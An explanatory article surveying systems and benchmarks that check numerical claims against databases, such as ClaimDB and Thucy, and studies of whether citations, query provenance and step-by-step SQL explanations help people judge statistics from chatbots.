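### One claim, three readings

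Suppose an article about the made-up state with two counties contains the sentence "62% of adults saw a dentist". The sentence doesn't specify a year or how to combine the counties, so the checker has to fill in both. Three readings lead to three different verdicts:

| Reading | Query result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All adults in the state, 2024 | 62% | Supported |
| The average county, 2024 | 70% | Contradicted |
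| All adults in the state, 2025 | No data | Cannot settle |

For the first reading, the checker can run this query, which returns "true":

`SELECT ROUND(100 * SUM(adults * saw_dentist) / SUM(adults)) = 62 FROM visits_2024`

The first reading is the most natural, but the second would fit an article that compares counties, and the third would fit one from early 2026 that discusses the year just ended. The word "supported" alone doesn't show which reading was checked. "Supported for all adults in 2024" takes only a few more words and lets the reader notice if the writer meant something else.

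### Early systems for checking articles

Jo and colleagues built AggChecker, which works like a spell checker for numbers. An author provides an article and the dataset behind it, and the software colours the claims that seem to be wrong. It tries thousands of possible queries that could express a claim, gives each a probability, and lets the user pick another if the most likely one is wrong.

AggChecker also uses the stated number to help identify the right query. For the gambling claim, the wording and the rest of the article made a count of all gambling suspensions more than three times as likely as a count of lifetime bans for gambling. The first query returned 5 and the second returned 1. Since the article said one, the second query, which was correct, became more than three times as likely as the first.

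This works because most published claims are correct, so a match is good evidence that the query is right. When a claim is wrong, however, the method favours any wrong query that happens to produce the wrong number. If a checker tries ten wrong queries and each has an independent 5% chance of matching, at least one will match about 40% of the time. Jo and colleagues therefore treat a match as strong evidence but not proof.

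Tests of AggChecker on 392 claims in 53 public articles, some from major newspapers, found errors in about a third of the articles. People checked articles about six times faster with AggChecker than with an ordinary SQL tool.

*Scrutinizer* (2020) describes a similar system for teams of checkers. Its model case was the International Energy Agency, whose annual report has more than 600 pages and draws on hundreds of tables. An expert needed several minutes to find the data and write the query for one claim.

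### Benchmarks with small tables and real claims

The first large benchmark, TabFact (2020), has roughly 118,000 claims about 16,000 Wikipedia tables, and each claim is either true or false. Checking them may involve counting, averaging or comparing rows. FEVEROUS (2021) combines tables with text and adds a third verdict for claims that the evidence can't settle, but only about 10% of its 87,026 claims need numerical reasoning. SEM-TAB-FACTS (2021) uses tables from scientific articles and also tests whether a system can find the evidence for its verdict. SciTab (2023) has 1,225 claims from computer science papers, and many of the claims take several steps to check.

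The tables in such benchmarks have fewer than 100 rows on average, according to Devasier and colleagues. A model can read a table of that size in full, so these benchmarks test whether it understands the table, not whether it can find the right table among thousands or write a query for one too long to read.

For *QuanTemp*, V, Anand and colleagues (2024) collected 15,514 numeric claims made in public from 45 fact-checking organisations, with the verdicts true, false or conflicting. The evidence is text from the web, and they removed results from fact-checking sites so that systems couldn't copy the verdict. One claim is that under a Republican tax plan, US families making $86,000 would see an average tax increase of $794. That figure is real, but it applied only to 8 million households, about 6.5% of those in the income groups concerned. A checker that only searched for the number would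 find it and might approve the claim.

The best system scored 58.3 on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three verdicts. Each F1 score combines how many of the claims with that verdict the system finds and how often it is right when it gives that verdict. Always answering "false" would be right for 57% of the test claims but would score only about 24. The models are now old. V, Prabhu and Anand (2025), in *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition*, have since released a successor that pairs each claim with relevant evidence.

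Strong and Vlachos (2025), in *TSVer*, checked 304 real claims against 400 statistical series from Our World in Data. They added a verdict for conflicting evidence and cherry-picking, because the choice of years can decide whether a claim looks true. For example, when checking a 2021 claim by Boris Johnson about Britain's emissions and economy, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared 1990 with 2019, which supported the claim. The human annotators and the original fact-check also included 2020, when the pandemic changed the figures.

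Gemini 2.5 Pro got 63.6% of the verdicts right and GPT-5.2 got 62.9%. About 54% of the claims are refuted, so a checker that always answered "refuted" would score only about ten points lower. The models had particular trouble choosing the same series and years as the annotators.

### ClaimDB

*ClaimDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 53,368 claims about 80 databases. The average claim comes with 11 tables and 4.6 million records, which would take about 110 million tokens as text. That is too much for a model to read, so it has to write queries.

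The claims come from BIRD, the text-to-SQL benchmark. From about 11,000 questions, Theologitis and colleagues kept 6,500 whose gold queries combine a lot of data, for example by averaging, sorting or joining at least three tables. They ran each gold query, and GPT-5 used the answer to write claims that agreed with it and claims that contradicted it, along with claims that the database can't settle. Three models from other companies then screened every claim, and the researchers removed the roughly 14% that at least one model rejected. The final set has 12,855 supported claims, 16,529 contradicted claims and 23,984 that the database can't settle.

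The test used about 1,000 claims, a third of each kind. Each model could run up to 20 SQL queries per claim. The table shows the share of each kind that five of the models judged correctly:

| Model | Supported | Contradicted | Cannot settle | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 75% | 95% | 78% | 83% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 68% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80% | 93% | 67% | 80% |
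| gpt-oss 20B | 67% | 69% | 86% | 74% |
| Qwen3 8B | 31% | 31% | 94% | 52% |

Of the 30 models, 17 scored below 55%. Without access to the database, GPT-5 mini got 37%, barely more than the 33% expected from guessing, so it could not have done well from memory.

GPT-5 mini's queries ran without error 93% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5's did so 99% of the time. Failed queries were no more common among wrong verdicts than among right ones. Theologitis and colleagues conclude that the stronger models fail at reasoning, meaning they write valid queries that don't test the claim.

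### Too few abstentions and too many

The models tested in ClaimDB abstained either too rarely or too often. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never abstained on claims that the data could settle, but they gave a definite verdict on 22% and 32%, respectively, of the claims that it couldn't. Qwen3 8B recognised nearly all of the claims that the data couldn't settle because it abstained on most of the others too.

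The unsettled claims are opinions, claims about hypothetical events, and claims about subjects the database doesn't cover. One of the harder examples is the claim that crimes in Chicago's Central district disproportionately involve tourists; the database has no information about tourists. GPT-5 didn't have to write claims about values missing from subjects the database does cover, such as the CDC's dental figure for 2023. Such gaps are common in official statistics, and the scores provide little information about how well models handle them.

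The best models have weaknesses besides abstention. GPT-5 mini recognised 95% of the contradicted claims but only 75% of the supported ones, and it called nearly all the other supported claims contradicted. Its "contradicted" verdicts were right only 71% of the time, compared with 87.5% for "supported" and 96% for "cannot settle".

A likely reason is that a wrong query usually returns a number different from the one in the claim, so the checker rejects the claim whether or not it is true. When the claim is false, the checker gets credit for a correct verdict despite the wrong query. The OECD project has direct evidence of this. The system of Devasier and colleagues had used the right table for only 37% of the claims it called false, compared with 75% of those it called true.

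Faulty gold queries in BIRD could produce the same pattern. If the gold answer is wrong, a "supported" claim based on it is probably false, and a model that finds the real answer is marked wrong. But a "contradicted" claim will usually still be false. Theologitis and colleagues took their test claims from a part of BIRD that other researchers had cleaned, but the Illinois audit found many errors there too. One example in the ClaimDB paper repeats the K-12 mistake by turning a question about grades 1 through 12 into a "supported" claim about K-12. Some of GPT-5 mini's false alarms may therefore be correct verdicts.

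False alarms matter more in ordinary use than in the benchmark, because most published numbers are presumably right. Suppose a checker with GPT-5 mini's error rates examined 1,000 statements, 900 true and 100 false. It would correctly flag about 95 of the false statements but also flag about 200 of the true ones, so about a third of its warnings would point to actual errors. AggChecker favors queries that match the claim, which reduces false alarms but also lets more wrong numbers pass.

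Theologitis and colleagues tested only small commercial models (such as the "mini", "nano", "Flash" and "Haiku" versions) and open models with fewer than 70 billion parameters, so the 83% doesn't measure the best AI available in late 2026. They didn't test the full GPT-5, Claude's Sonnet and Opus models or Gemini's Pro models, all of which have since had successors. They also gave the models only one tool, SQL. Larger models would probably score higher, although errors inherited from BIRD may keep even a perfect checker below 100%.

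### Thucy and the meaning of "downtown"

*Thucy* (Theologitis and Suciu, 2026) divides the work among four agents. One surveys the available databases, one answers questions about their schemas, and one writes and runs SQL. The fourth directs the others and writes a report that includes the queries behind its verdict. Thucy scored 94.3% on TabFact's smaller test set, compared with 88.7% for the best earlier system.

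The division of labour may not explain the whole improvement, because Thucy's directing agent ran on GPT-5, whereas the earlier record came from GPT-4 Turbo. Theologitis and Suciu still scored 93.7% when they ran the three other agents on GPT-4o mini, an older, weaker model, but they kept GPT-5 as the directing agent. TabFact gives the checker one small table per claim, so it doesn't test Thucy's ability to search several databases. In *A Multi-Agent Approach for Claim Verification from Tabular Data Documents*, Saha, Lakshmanan and Ng (2026) similarly divide the work among a planner, an executor and a verifier. They report 80–100% of the best performance with models of 27 to 92 billion parameters instead of 235 billion.

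Thucy's work on real claims is more informative than its benchmark score. In 2025, news outlets reported that violent crime in downtown Seattle had fallen by 36% between June and August from the same months of 2024. Thucy checked this against the police department's public data. It defined "downtown" as three neighbourhoods, also tried adding a fourth, and labelled the claim inaccurate. Theologitis and Suciu then changed the query to count crimes within a certain distance of the central library. They later found the original source, which referred to the police department's "M sectors", and Thucy verified the claim using that wording.

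| Definition of downtown | Violent crimes, summer 2024 | Summer 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 0.5 km of the library | 30 | 37 | +23% |
| Within 0.7 km | 112 | 87 | −22% |
| Within 1.5 km | 302 | 289 | −4% |
| Police sector M | 105 | 67 | −36% |

Every row is a correct count from the same database. The published figure was right for the area its source had in mind, but the news reports left that area out. Thucy chooses among four verdicts, from "verified" to "inaccurate", but it has no verdict for claims the data can't settle, which would have been the best answer for the claim as the news outlets worded it.

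About half of the values in the neighbourhood column were also missing, so Thucy's first query ignored many crimes. Theologitis and Suciu discovered this because the report included the SQL, but a reader who doesn't know SQL would probably have accepted the verdict. The check cost about 20 cents, which is cheap for a newspaper but would be expensive for a chatbot that had to check every number in every answer.

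### Checking summaries of text records

Sometimes the number comes from text that nobody has turned into a table. For example, a model's summary of thousands of customer reviews might include the claim that most of them are positive. Checking this requires judging each review and then counting the results. *EVERGREEN* (Lee, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model labels individual records and ordinary database operations count, compare or rank the labels.

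To save money, Evergreen stops checking as soon as the answer is clear. For example, one review can confirm that some customers like the chicken salad. For claims about proportions, it can read a random sample until the result is statistically clear. It then cites the records behind its verdict, such as the single review that confirms or refutes the claim.

The researchers, from Brown University and the data company Snowflake, tested Evergreen on 32 claims about restaurant reviews and customer support conversations. With Claude Opus 4.6, it detected unsupported claims with an F1 score of 0.94 and cost $5.05 per claim, compared with $15.88 without the shortcuts. With a cheaper Qwen model, it scored 0.87 at 18 cents per claim, while the best competing method scored 0.83 at $1.29. The saving is large, but with so few claims, the difference between 0.87 and 0.83 represents only one or two verdicts.

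The sampling can let false claims pass. In this test, Evergreen could confirm a claim about all records once it was 95% confident that at least 95% of them fitted. One claim was that no review of a certain restaurant mentions vegan options. About 80 of the dataset's 1,609 reviews could mention them and the claim might still pass. Evergreen also had trouble with exact counts and close rankings, because a few wrong labels can change them.

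### When a second check helps

Checking after a query is most useful when the query was right but the model misreported the result. *DataSTORM* (2026) describes a system that writes research reports from databases and cites the SQL behind its numbers. One of its developers examined 50 of these numbers by hand. The query was right for 47 of them and uncertain for the other three. But five of the 50 numbers didn't correctly reflect the result the database returned, and another two were unclear. These errors had got past the system's fact-checking module.

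A check like Solatorio's, which compares each number with its stored record, could catch many of these errors but not a wrong query. To catch a wrong query, the checker has to derive its own query from the sentence.

A new query helps only if it doesn't repeat the original mistake. Suppose a model joins the `clinics` table by mistake and reports that 65% of adults in the made-up state saw a dentist. A checker that writes the correct query gets 62% and rejects the claim. If the checker makes the same join, it also gets 65% and marks the number as supported, so the user sees a wrong figure that appears to be independently confirmed. The risk is greatest when the same model writes and checks the claim, or when the checker only reviews the original query.

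Using a different model for the check should make shared mistakes less common. When Theologitis and colleagues built ClaimDB, they excluded OpenAI's models from the screening because GPT-5 had written the claims. But a different model won't help if the data causes the mistake. Any checker that filtered Seattle's crimes by neighbourhood would have missed the records with no neighbourhood. Theologitis and Suciu confirmed Thucy's final count on the police department's public dashboard, which is a good way to detect a faulty query. The dashboard reports the same department's records, however, so it would repeat any mistake officers made in recording the crimes.

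## Whether a visible source helps people judge a number

Readers can catch errors that software misses, but only if they can find a number's source and take the trouble to check it. In an experiment with 308 people, source links made participants more likely to accept a chatbot's right answers and less likely to accept its wrong ones. They still accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers, and most never opened a link. The questions were about general knowledge, not official statistics, and a link shows much less than a database query can.

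### What a query shows that a link does not

Suppose a chatbot reports that 62% of adults in the made-up state with two counties saw a dentist, and links to the state health department's website. Readers can identify the publisher from the link, but not which year or counties the figure covers, or whether the model added up people or averaged percentages. The chatbot could attach the same link to the wrong answers of 70%, 65% and 75%.

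A structured query can leave a fuller record:

```
answer: 62%
dataset: visits_2024, version of 3 March 2025
rows: county A, county B
columns: adults, saw_dentist
filters: none
computation: SUM(adults * saw_dentist) / SUM(adults)
```

Anyone with access to that version of the data can rerun the computation and get 62%. The version matters because agencies revise their figures, so a linked page may show a different number by the time a reader opens it.

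The record starts with the values in the database, so it doesn't show how the survey produced 0.60 for county A. It also can't show that the computation fits the question. If the user wanted the average of the county figures, the right answer was 70%, but the record for 62% would look just as complete.

### Where, why and how

Database researchers distinguish several kinds of provenance. Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001), in *Why and Where*, described the first two in the list below, and Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, added the third. The definitions follow a survey by Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), *Provenance in Databases*:

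- **Where-provenance:** the cells from which a query copied a value.
- **Why-provenance:** the sets of input rows that are enough to produce a row of the result.
- **How-provenance:** the way the query combined those rows.

The where-provenance of Connecticut's 0.7519 is simply the cell for all adults in the row for Connecticut in 2024. The 62% has no where-provenance because the query calculated it instead of copying it from a cell. Software can still highlight the four cells used in the calculation, which hold the two populations and the two shares.

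Why-provenance for the 62% points to the rows for counties A and B. Strictly, Cheney and colleagues define why-provenance for queries that select and join rows, but the idea carries over to totals. Knowing the rows doesn't help much with the dentist question, because the wrong answer of 70% uses the same two rows and differs in what the query did with them.

How-provenance records this as a formula. Each row gets a label, such as a for county A, b for county B, and c₁ to c₄ for the four clinics. The labels are multiplied when a query joins rows, and added when there are several ways to reach the same result. If a query joins the counties to their clinics and lists the county names, county B gets the formula

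b·c₂ + b·c₃ + b·c₄

The three terms mean that county B appears three times, which is the duplication that turned 62% into 65%.

The formula also helps when someone distrusts part of the data. Green and colleagues give an example of two results that depend on the same rows, r and s, so a plain list of contributing rows would be identical for both. The first result has the formula 2r² + rs and the second has 2s² + rs. If r turns out to be unreliable, setting it to zero eliminates the first result, because its formula becomes zero, but keeps the second, whose formula becomes 2s².

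These formulas don't cover sums, which the 62% needs. Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011), in *Provenance for Aggregate Queries*, solved this by attaching labels to the values as well as the rows. The number of adults who saw a dentist becomes

a⊗540,000 + b⊗80,000

where ⊗ attaches a label to a value. The number of adults is a⊗900,000 + b⊗100,000. Setting both labels to 1 gives 620,000 out of a million, or 62%. If county B's survey proves faulty, setting b to zero gives 540,000 out of 900,000, or 60%, without another query. The division is an extra step, since the method itself covers only operations such as sums and minimums, where the order of the values doesn't matter.

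For the query with the needless join, the first sum becomes

(a·c₁)⊗540,000 + (b·c₂ + b·c₃ + b·c₄)⊗80,000

With every label set to 1, this is 780,000 instead of 620,000, and the formula shows exactly where the extra 160,000 people came from.

Labeling only the rows would be impractical for sums, because the software would have to store a separate total for every combination of rows that somebody might later remove. Twenty rows have more than a million combinations. Amsterdamer and colleagues' formula stays manageable as the data grows. *Provenance of HAVING Queries in Semirings with Monus* (2026) continues research on the theory, dealing with queries that filter on a total, such as a request for counties with more than two clinics.

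A value's provenance depends on the query that ran, and another correct query may give the same value a different provenance. In an example from Cheney and colleagues, a travel agency's name appears in two tables, and two queries return the name but copy it from different tables. A highlighted cell therefore shows where the query that ran found the value, which may also be stored elsewhere.

### A measure of calibrated trust

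A simple measure of calibrated trust is the difference between two acceptance rates:

calibrated trust = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

Suppose readers accept 80% of a chatbot's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Their calibrated trust, the difference between these rates, is 20 points. The developer then adds a source to every answer, and readers accept 90% of the right answers and 75% of the wrong ones. The sources have made readers trust the chatbot more, but their calibrated trust has fallen to 15 points, which means they are worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

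Showing a source can still be worthwhile, depending on how accurate the answers are and what they are used for. If 80 of every 100 answers are right, readers accept 72 right answers with a source instead of 64 without one, and 15 wrong answers instead of 12. Accepting eight more right answers and three more wrong ones may be a good trade for trivia but a bad one for drug doses. If only half the answers are right, readers accept five more right answers and about eight more wrong ones.

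The measure is also zero both for someone who believes every number and for someone who believes none, so it is best to report the two acceptance rates alongside it.

### Do links improve judgment or only trust?

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see zero, one or five citations. Participants who saw citations got either valid ones, found by searching the web for the answer's text, or random ones, taken from earlier participants' questions.

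Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The increase is less than a fifth of a standard deviation, and the difference between one citation and five may be due to chance.

Ding and colleagues report that trust rose even when the citations were random, but their regression supports this only weakly. The estimated effect of having citations is 0.39 points, and it falls by 0.27 if they are random, which leaves 0.12. The standard error is about 0.09 for both the 0.39 and the 0.27, and the real uncertainty is probably larger because the analysis treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people. It is safer to conclude that random citations raise trust less than valid ones do, and may not raise it at all.

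Participants rarely checked the citations. The study counted a check when someone moved the mouse over a citation to see its web address, which happened for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. Among participants who saw five citations, 58% checked at least once, compared with 25% of those who saw one, though five citations are also easier to hover over by accident.

Participants gave lower ratings to the answers they checked. Ding and colleagues describe this as a decrease in trust when people check, but participants chose which answers to check, so they may have checked the ones they already doubted. The researchers' own theory predicts this, since it holds that people monitor what they don't trust. Checking a random citation had no measurable effect on trust in later answers.

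The study didn't compare trust in right and wrong answers, so it can't show whether citations improved anyone's judgment. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, did make that comparison. Their 308 participants, all adults in the United States, each answered eight difficult questions with two possible answers. They had help from a fictional model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some of its answers came with an explanation, some with three clickable sources, some with both and some with neither:

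| Answer came with | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Calibrated trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

The values are negative because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often seemed more plausible than its right ones. The changes are therefore more informative than the values themselves. Sources raised calibrated trust by about 16 points without an explanation and by about 8 points with one. Explanations made people accept more of both the right and wrong answers.

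Sources also made people more confident, including when Theta was wrong. When Theta's wrong answers came with sources but no explanation, participants rated their confidence in the answers they submitted at 5.43 out of 7, even though 68% of those answers were wrong. The rating was 4.92 when Theta's wrong answers came with neither.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. The results differ a lot between answers where participants opened one and answers where they didn't:

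| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Calibrated trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened a source | 81.7% | 63.0% | +18.7 points |
| Had sources but opened none | 74.8% | 75.8% | −1.0 points |
| Had no sources | 72.7% | 80.5% | −7.8 points |

Opening a source probably helped, but the people who did so may have been more careful to begin with. They also spent about twice as long on the question, 2.1 minutes instead of 1.1, and still accepted 63% of the wrong answers.

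This was a favourable test for links because the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so a participant who opened one had a good chance of finding the right answer. Kim and colleagues warn that poor sources might make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

Neither experiment tested provenance in the strict sense, because ChatGPT wrote the answers and the researchers used a separate search tool to find links to go with them. The links could confirm or contradict an answer, but they weren't its source. People may not make this distinction. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud, and one said, "I would think of the citation itself as an explanation."

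### Official links and popular answers

A link to an official dataset can be less useful than the links in Kim and colleagues' experiment. In the US Digital Corps pilot, chatbots described federal health data well but usually failed to retrieve the figures. Mendoza and colleagues write that this gives a model "a veneer of authority". A user could follow the link, find a real government website, and still use a figure that the model had queried wrongly or that the dataset never contained. ChatGPT sent 12 million visits to federal websites in August 2025, so many people could make this mistake.

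The pilot tested models, not users, so the warning is a prediction about how people will behave, though a plausible one. The sources in Kim and colleagues' study helped because the linked pages tended to contain the right answer. The home page of a large dataset usually doesn't, so a visitor learns only that the dataset exists.

Google's evaluation of DataGemma did involve users, but it measured which answers they liked. Radhakrishnan and colleagues showed outside raters two answers side by side, one from the ordinary model and one with figures from Data Commons:

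| Design | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Database value beside the model's number | 62% of 101 preferred it | 76% of 101 preferred it |
| Tables fetched before the answer | 92% of 24 preferred it | 100% of 29 preferred it |

The second row covers only answers that used the tables, so it excludes the roughly three-quarters of questions for which the design supplied no statistics.

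These preferences don't measure calibrated trust, because the raters never had to decide whether to believe a number. About four in ten of the database values in the first design were wrong for the sentence, yet raters still tended to prefer that design. Radhakrishnan and colleagues suggest that raters simply like answers with statistics in them. If so, a model that made up more statistics might also have done well.

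### Putting the query into plain words

A query is a better record than a link, but most people can't read SQL. Two older studies tested tools that turn each part of a query into a numbered sentence, which the user can then correct in ordinary language. For the query that returned 65%, the sentences might be:

1. Match each county with its dental clinics.
2. In every matched row, multiply the number of adults by the share who saw a dentist.
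3. Add up the results and divide by the total number of adults in the matched rows.

Someone who has never used SQL can still ask why the first step involves clinics.

*Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (2023) introduced one of these tools, called STEPS. *SQLucid* (2024) describes a later tool that also highlights the data behind each sentence of its explanation and shows the result after each step. Both tools use fixed rules to generate their explanations from the SQL, so the explanation should match the query that ran, while a language model's summary might not.

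Participants in both studies used the new tool and two competing tools. One competing tool let them change parts of a query with drop-down menus, and the other gave them multiple-choice questions. They had ten minutes with each tool to complete eight tasks from the Spider benchmark.

| | STEPS study | SQLucid study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 24 | 30 |
| Participants who had never used SQL | 10 | 15 |
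| Completed tasks that were right, new tool | 86% | 85% |
| Completed tasks that were right, drop-down menus | 68% | 67% |
| Completed tasks that were right, multiple-choice questions | 57% | 56% |

In the SQLucid study, all three tools used the same model, whose first query was right only about half the time. Of the tasks participants thought they had completed, 15% had a wrong final query with SQLucid, compared with 33% and 44% with the other two tools.

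That is a large improvement, but it doesn't measure calibrated trust. The scores combine two skills, noticing an error and repairing it, and don't give separate acceptance rates for right and wrong queries. The participants were also university students who had watched a tutorial, practised, and knew their task was to get the query right. People who ask a chatbot for a statistic usually have no such preparation or instructions.

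People also make mistakes that a clear explanation doesn't prevent. When a simulated user identified and described every error perfectly, STEPS reached about 98% accuracy on the Spider benchmark, compared with 86% when real people used it. The two tests aren't strictly comparable, but human error probably explains much of the gap.

One of SQLucid's developers later used it for 100 tasks and got 89 right. In five of the failures, the developer had misunderstood the data. For a question about French citizens, the query searched for people whose citizenship was "French", but the database stored "France". Checking the stored values would reveal the problem, but reading "Keep the records where citizenship is French" wouldn't, because the sentence makes sense.

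It is less clear how much the highlighting and step-by-step results add. A second SQLucid study removed them for some tasks:

| Version | Tasks completed, out of 8 | Completed tasks that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences only | 4.9 | 81.6% |
| With highlighted data | 5.5 | 83.1% |
| With step-by-step results | 5.9 | 83.5% |
| With both | 6.4 | 84.3% |

The study had only eight participants, so the difference between 81.6% and 84.3% is about one task across the whole group. The extra features seem to have made people faster without making them much more accurate. People were also most confident with both features, and a display that raises confidence more than accuracy can make them more confident in wrong answers.

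### Four ways to show a source

The table compares four designs for the faulty answer of 65%. The last column is a judgment about what a reader could notice, because none of the studies compared all four.

| Design | What appears with the 65% | What could give the error away |
|---|---|---|
| Plain link | The health department's website | Only a page that gives the correct state figure |
| Highlighted cells | The two populations and the two shares | Very little, since all four values are correct |
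| Restated query | "Match each county with its dental clinics" | The unexpected mention of clinics |
| Flag for a different number | A warning that the model's own figure was 62% | The disagreement, if the model remembers correctly |

Highlighting works best for a value that the query copied. If a chatbot gives 73.0% as the share of all adults in Connecticut who saw a dentist, a reader can spot the mistake when the highlighted cell is in the column for men. For a calculated value, the display has to include the joined rows so that a reader can notice errors the original table wouldn't show, such as county B appearing three times.

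Restating the query covers more kinds of error, but only if somebody reads the restatement. Three sentences are manageable, but a 180-line query would produce a very long list that most people would presumably skip.

A flag takes the least effort from the reader because it appears only when there may be a problem. DataGemma's first design already puts the model's number beside the database value, so software could easily flag any difference between them. But the results from Radhakrishnan and colleagues suggest that flags would appear so often that users would soon learn to ignore them. For the larger model, exactly one of the two numbers was right in about 56% of cases, so the numbers must have differed in all of those. Both were wrong in another 27%, and they probably differed in most of these cases too. If they differed in all of them, software would have flagged 83% of the numbers, and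 the database value would have been right in 59% of the flagged cases.

Current models have memorized more statistics, so disagreements should be rarer and more informative, at least for well-known figures. For obscure ones, the model's number is largely a guess, and a warning based on it could make people doubt a correct official figure. A developer could limit the flag to large differences, such as a factor of ten, which would catch 0.62% in place of 62% but miss 65% in place of 62%. Radhakrishnan and colleagues list side-by-side numbers, highlighted differences, footnotes and pop-up notes as options, and leave testing them to future work.

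A flag can also point to a particular part of the query. *SQLens* criticises tools that give a whole query one confidence score, because the score doesn't help the user find the mistake. Its system combines warning signs from the database and a language model to identify the suspicious clause. For the 65%, that would ideally be `JOIN clinics`. Users seem to want this kind of help. Seven of the 30 participants in the main *SQLucid* study asked for a confidence score on each step so they could focus on the doubtful ones. But the warning signs are unreliable, and people may take the absence of a flag as proof that a step is correct.

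### Experts or everyone

One view is that provenance mainly serves experts. Theologitis and Suciu write that the SQL their fact-checker Thucy reports gives "full transparency to expert users familiar with SQL". They also distinguish systems whose reasoning people can follow from systems whose results people can reproduce. Reproducing a result usually takes technical skill. Ordinary users rarely hover over a citation, let alone run a query, and most would not understand a provenance formula like b·c₂ + b·c₃ + b·c₄.

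Provenance can still protect those users if experts act on it. Similarly, few customers read a company's accounts, but auditors do. Stored queries allow searches that links to a website would not. If an agency discovers a mistake in `visits_2024`, it can find every answer that used the table. It can also look for queries that join `clinics` for no good reason.

This protection depends on somebody keeping the records and checking them. A wrong figure in a newspaper has many readers, and one of them may complain. If each reader has a 2% chance of catching the error, there is an 87% chance that at least one of a hundred readers will catch it. An answer in a private chat normally has a single reader, so the chance stays at 2%. An auditor can't check the figure if the only copy of the query is in that conversation.

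The other view is that provenance can help everyone if the display is simple enough. Good sources improved calibrated trust among the non-experts in Kim and colleagues' experiment. In the main SQLucid study, participants who had never used SQL got 5.4 of the eight tasks right with the new tool, compared with 5.9 for experts. With only five experts, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. But the beginners got only 3.3 tasks right with the drop-down menus, so the choice of tool mattered much more than expertise.

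Kim and colleagues also found that people can use the numbers inside an answer to test it. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Theta wrongly answered yes, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves, two of them with numbers. Participants accepted 69.7% of the answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Because only three questions had contradictory explanations, some of the difference may come from the questions themselves. People could notice the contradictions without special training or clicking anything, though most missed or ignored them.

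An answer from a database could use this by including the inputs in the sentence, as in "62% of adults saw a dentist in 2024 (620,000 of 1 million)". The faulty query would produce "65% (780,000 of 1.2 million)", and a resident who knows that the state has about a million adults might notice the error. This seems more promising for ordinary readers than a link or a block of SQL, because they see the evidence without having to look for it. However, these experiments did not test this format on official statistics.

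A visible source wouldn't help people catch every error. If a StatGPT user picked the wrong series for Japan's government debt, the answer could correctly give the dataset, year and official value but still report the wrong measure of debt.
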